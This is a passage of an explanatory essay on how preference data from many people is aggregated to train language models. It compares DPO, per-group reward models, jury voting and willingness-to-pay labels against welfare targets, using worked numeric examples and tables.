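We can estimate V from pairs of answers given by the same person, but not from anonymous data, at least with the broad class of estimators considered. If we asked each person twice and their mistakes were independent, 40.5% would choose B both times. If everyone were alike, only 35.7% would (0.598²). The difference of 0.048 is the variance in people's chances of choosing B. Dividing it by the squared slope of the curve gives an estimate of V, and solving for d then gives 0.50, the true gain. In practice, developers can avoid repeating questions by training a model on pairs of different questions answered by the same person, then using it to predict how people would answer if a question were repeated.

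The correction works less well when people disagree more. If half gain 3 and half lose 1, the true average gain is 1, but no positive value of d satisfies the corrected formula. In a small simulation by Shirali and colleagues, two thirds of people preferred outputs on either side of a middle position. DPO favoured the middle, while the corrected version favoured the two sides, which had higher average utility.

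### Labels from every type of person

Developers can recover the order of average utilities exactly if they collect a label from every type of person for each pair and keep only the comparisons on which all types agree. In the example above, both types choose B 30.9% of the time and both choose A 11.4% of the time. B therefore wins 73.1% of the agreed comparisons. This equals σ(1), where 1 is the sum of the two gains, 1.5 and −0.5. The method works for any number of equally large types, because multiplying Bradley–Terry odds adds the differences in utility.

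However, the method discards 58% of the comparisons in this example. With ten types that are all evenly split, only one comparison in 512 would remain. Shirali and colleagues studied direct training, as in DPO, with losses that depend on the outputs only through the new and original models. They proved that with more than three types, any such loss that recovers the right system must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

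A test of the method used Meta's Llama-3-8B and three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The learned rewards agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary reward learning. For direct training, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. But the simulation drew new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so disagreements didn't reduce the amount of training data. Real annotators would have had to make many more comparisons to produce the same training set.

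### Personal reward models with an explicit rule

Shirali and colleagues suggest the more practical method of fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data. This uses every comparison but requires training and storing more models. It also assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. In a Bradley–Terry fit, someone who chooses very consistently gets large rewards, whether the consistency comes from strong preferences or just careful attention.

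Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, avoids adding rewards by letting personal reward models vote. Her system has the following steps:

1. Learn a few basic reward functions from many people's comparisons, and describe each person by how much weight they give to each function.
2. Choose a jury of these personal models. A language model proposes several answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks one.
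3. As values change, fit weights for new people while keeping the basic functions fixed.

The third step takes little effort, because a new juror needs only a few numbers. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough. She uses instant-runoff voting as the main rule because it is independent of clones, and language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers. However, instant-runoff voting can eliminate a Condorcet winner, as it did in Alaska.

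To test the system, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries with different weights on six moral values, such as care, equality and purity. Juries of 30 chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When jurors came from different centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On the other two, plurality and instant runoff usually picked one answer, while Borda and Copeland picked another.

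The choice of jurors mattered too. On the marriage question, the most frequent instant-runoff winner won in only 41% of 200 random mixed juries. These results come from invented populations and only three questions, so they can't show how often real juries would disagree. Freedman's main argument for the system is that people can inspect and change the aggregation. They then have to decide who sits on the jury, which answers are on the ballot and which rule to use.

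### Asking how much better an output is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. Suppose one version of a chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another gives slightly better answers on two others. The second version wins two of the three comparisons, although the first may be far more valuable.

No method that uses only comparisons of answers can always find the best model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers may disagree about which prompt matters more, yet both would label the answers identically. The method must then choose the same model for both developers, so it chooses the wrong model for one of them. The earlier impossibility results concern trade-offs between people, but this problem comes from trade-offs between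 prompts, so it arises even when there is only one person to satisfy.

Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace one answer with the other. If w is the amount, the reward model minimises the sum of

(r(new answer) − r(old answer) − w)²

Five annotators made more than 25,000 such judgements, in which nobody actually paid anything. They reported that these took roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons.

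In the first experiment, two simple models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured their choice in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum then fine-tuned a chatbot on the collected data:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
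| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favours it when the difference is substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Favours it when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method didn't make more correct choices overall, but it did better on the ones people cared about and worse on style, which is the trade-off Whitfill and Slocum intended. The gains are modest, and an AI model labeled which differences were substantive. In a separate simulation, the new method achieved 50% more reward than DPO, but it learned from exact reward differences, which no annotator can provide.

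### What the amounts mean

Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to a five-point scale, on which a 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a 1. Dollar amounts have definite sizes, but people may still use them differently. Suppose Ann would pay $10, $1 and $1 for three improvements, and Ben would pay $1, $0.10 and $0.10. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which makes Ann's and Ben's answers identical. This correction is good if Ben tends to write small numbers, and perhaps also if he has less money. If he cares less about the improvements, it gives him too much influence.

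The theorem that justifies the rescaling covers a single person's preferences, which stay the same if all of that person's utilities are multiplied by ten. When several people's utilities are combined, rescaling determines how much each person counts. It therefore shares a drawback with relative utilitarianism, because it removes real differences in how much people have at stake.

People can also exaggerate, even with a fixed budget, because it limits the total but not how they divide it. An annotator who values five improvements at $2 each can put all $10 on the one where the others disagree with her. Asking for amounts also doesn't make important differences easier to see, so annotators who overlook an incorrect drug dose won't offer to pay for correcting it.

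### Is average utility the right target?

Most of these methods aim for high average utility. Shirali and colleagues defend this target by asking which targets can be determined from people's choices. Suppose option X gives both Ann and Ben a utility of 2, while Y gives Ann 3 and Ben 1. The sums are equal, but the product of utilities, known as Nash welfare, favours X by 4 to 3, and the rule of helping whoever is worst off also favours X. Adding 10 to both of Ben's utilities doesn't change his choices, but it makes both rules favour Y, the product by 33 to 24. Choices alone therefore can't determine which option these rules favour. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice.

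An egalitarian can reply that if the data don't show how well off people are, we should find out, and that a limit of the data doesn't determine what is fair. Shirali and colleagues themselves call the choice a social and policy question, and say a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

One of their examples shows how the target affects what counts as a failure. Three equally large groups are choosing the length of a summary:

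| People | Utility of short | Utility of medium | Utility of long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| One third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

DPO favours the medium summary. Shirali and colleagues criticise this as promoting mediocrity, while Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency in the Borda count more kindly, as choosing a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Nash welfare and the worst-off rule also favour the medium summary, because it is the only length that gives everyone something. Copeland, maximin and Nash learning would choose it too, because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others.

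Another objection is that a single output, however well chosen, can leave the same minority with nothing every time. Proportional methods give each group influence in proportion to its size. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn several reward models and draw one at random for each answer, or that show users several answers at once. Freedman suggests choosing juries so that every sufficiently large group is represented.

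In the example with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, always producing A gives the 60% group 10 units each and everyone else nothing. If the system instead follows a randomly chosen person's favourite, the 60% get 7.1 on average, the 30% get 1.1 and the 10% get 0.5. Average utility falls from 6 to 4.64. Whether spreading utility more evenly justifies that loss depends partly on the subject. Variety does little harm in poems, but a system shouldn't give dangerous medical advice a tenth of the time because a tenth of people like it.

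Personalisation can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Shirali and colleagues think a single system may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### The same example under each method

The table below shows the results of the main methods for that example, in which 60% of people have utilities of 10, 3 and 2 for A, B and C, 30% have 0, 3 and 2, and 10% have 0, 1 and 2. The results assume that each pair comes up equally often, nobody makes mistakes, and everyone reports honestly on a common scale.

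| Method | Measure | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count, or a standard reward model | Average pairwise share | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | B |
| Copeland, or majority labels | Contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Maximin | Worst pairwise share | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
| Maximal lottery, or Nash learning | Chance of being picked | 100% | 0% | 0% | A |
| Instant runoff among personal models | First places | 60% | 30% | 10% | A |
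| Ratings, or averaged personal rewards | Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | A |
| Nash welfare | Geometric mean of utilities | 0 | 2.7 | 2 | B |
| Helping the worst off | Lowest utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Random person's favourite | Chance of being picked | 60% | 30% | 10% | A mixture |

The example makes the majority methods look better than they are, because the majority's favourite also has the highest average utility. In the Pell Grant example, where 80% of students would slightly rather not read about the grant, Copeland, maximin, instant runoff and Nash learning all leave it out, as the Borda count does. Averaging the students' ratings would favour mentioning it, but only if the ratings preserve the difference between the majority's loss of 1 unit and the other students' gain of 20. An assistant that followed a randomly chosen student's preference would mention the grant a fifth of the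 time, regardless of who was asking. A personalised assistant could mention it to the students who need it, if it could tell who they were.
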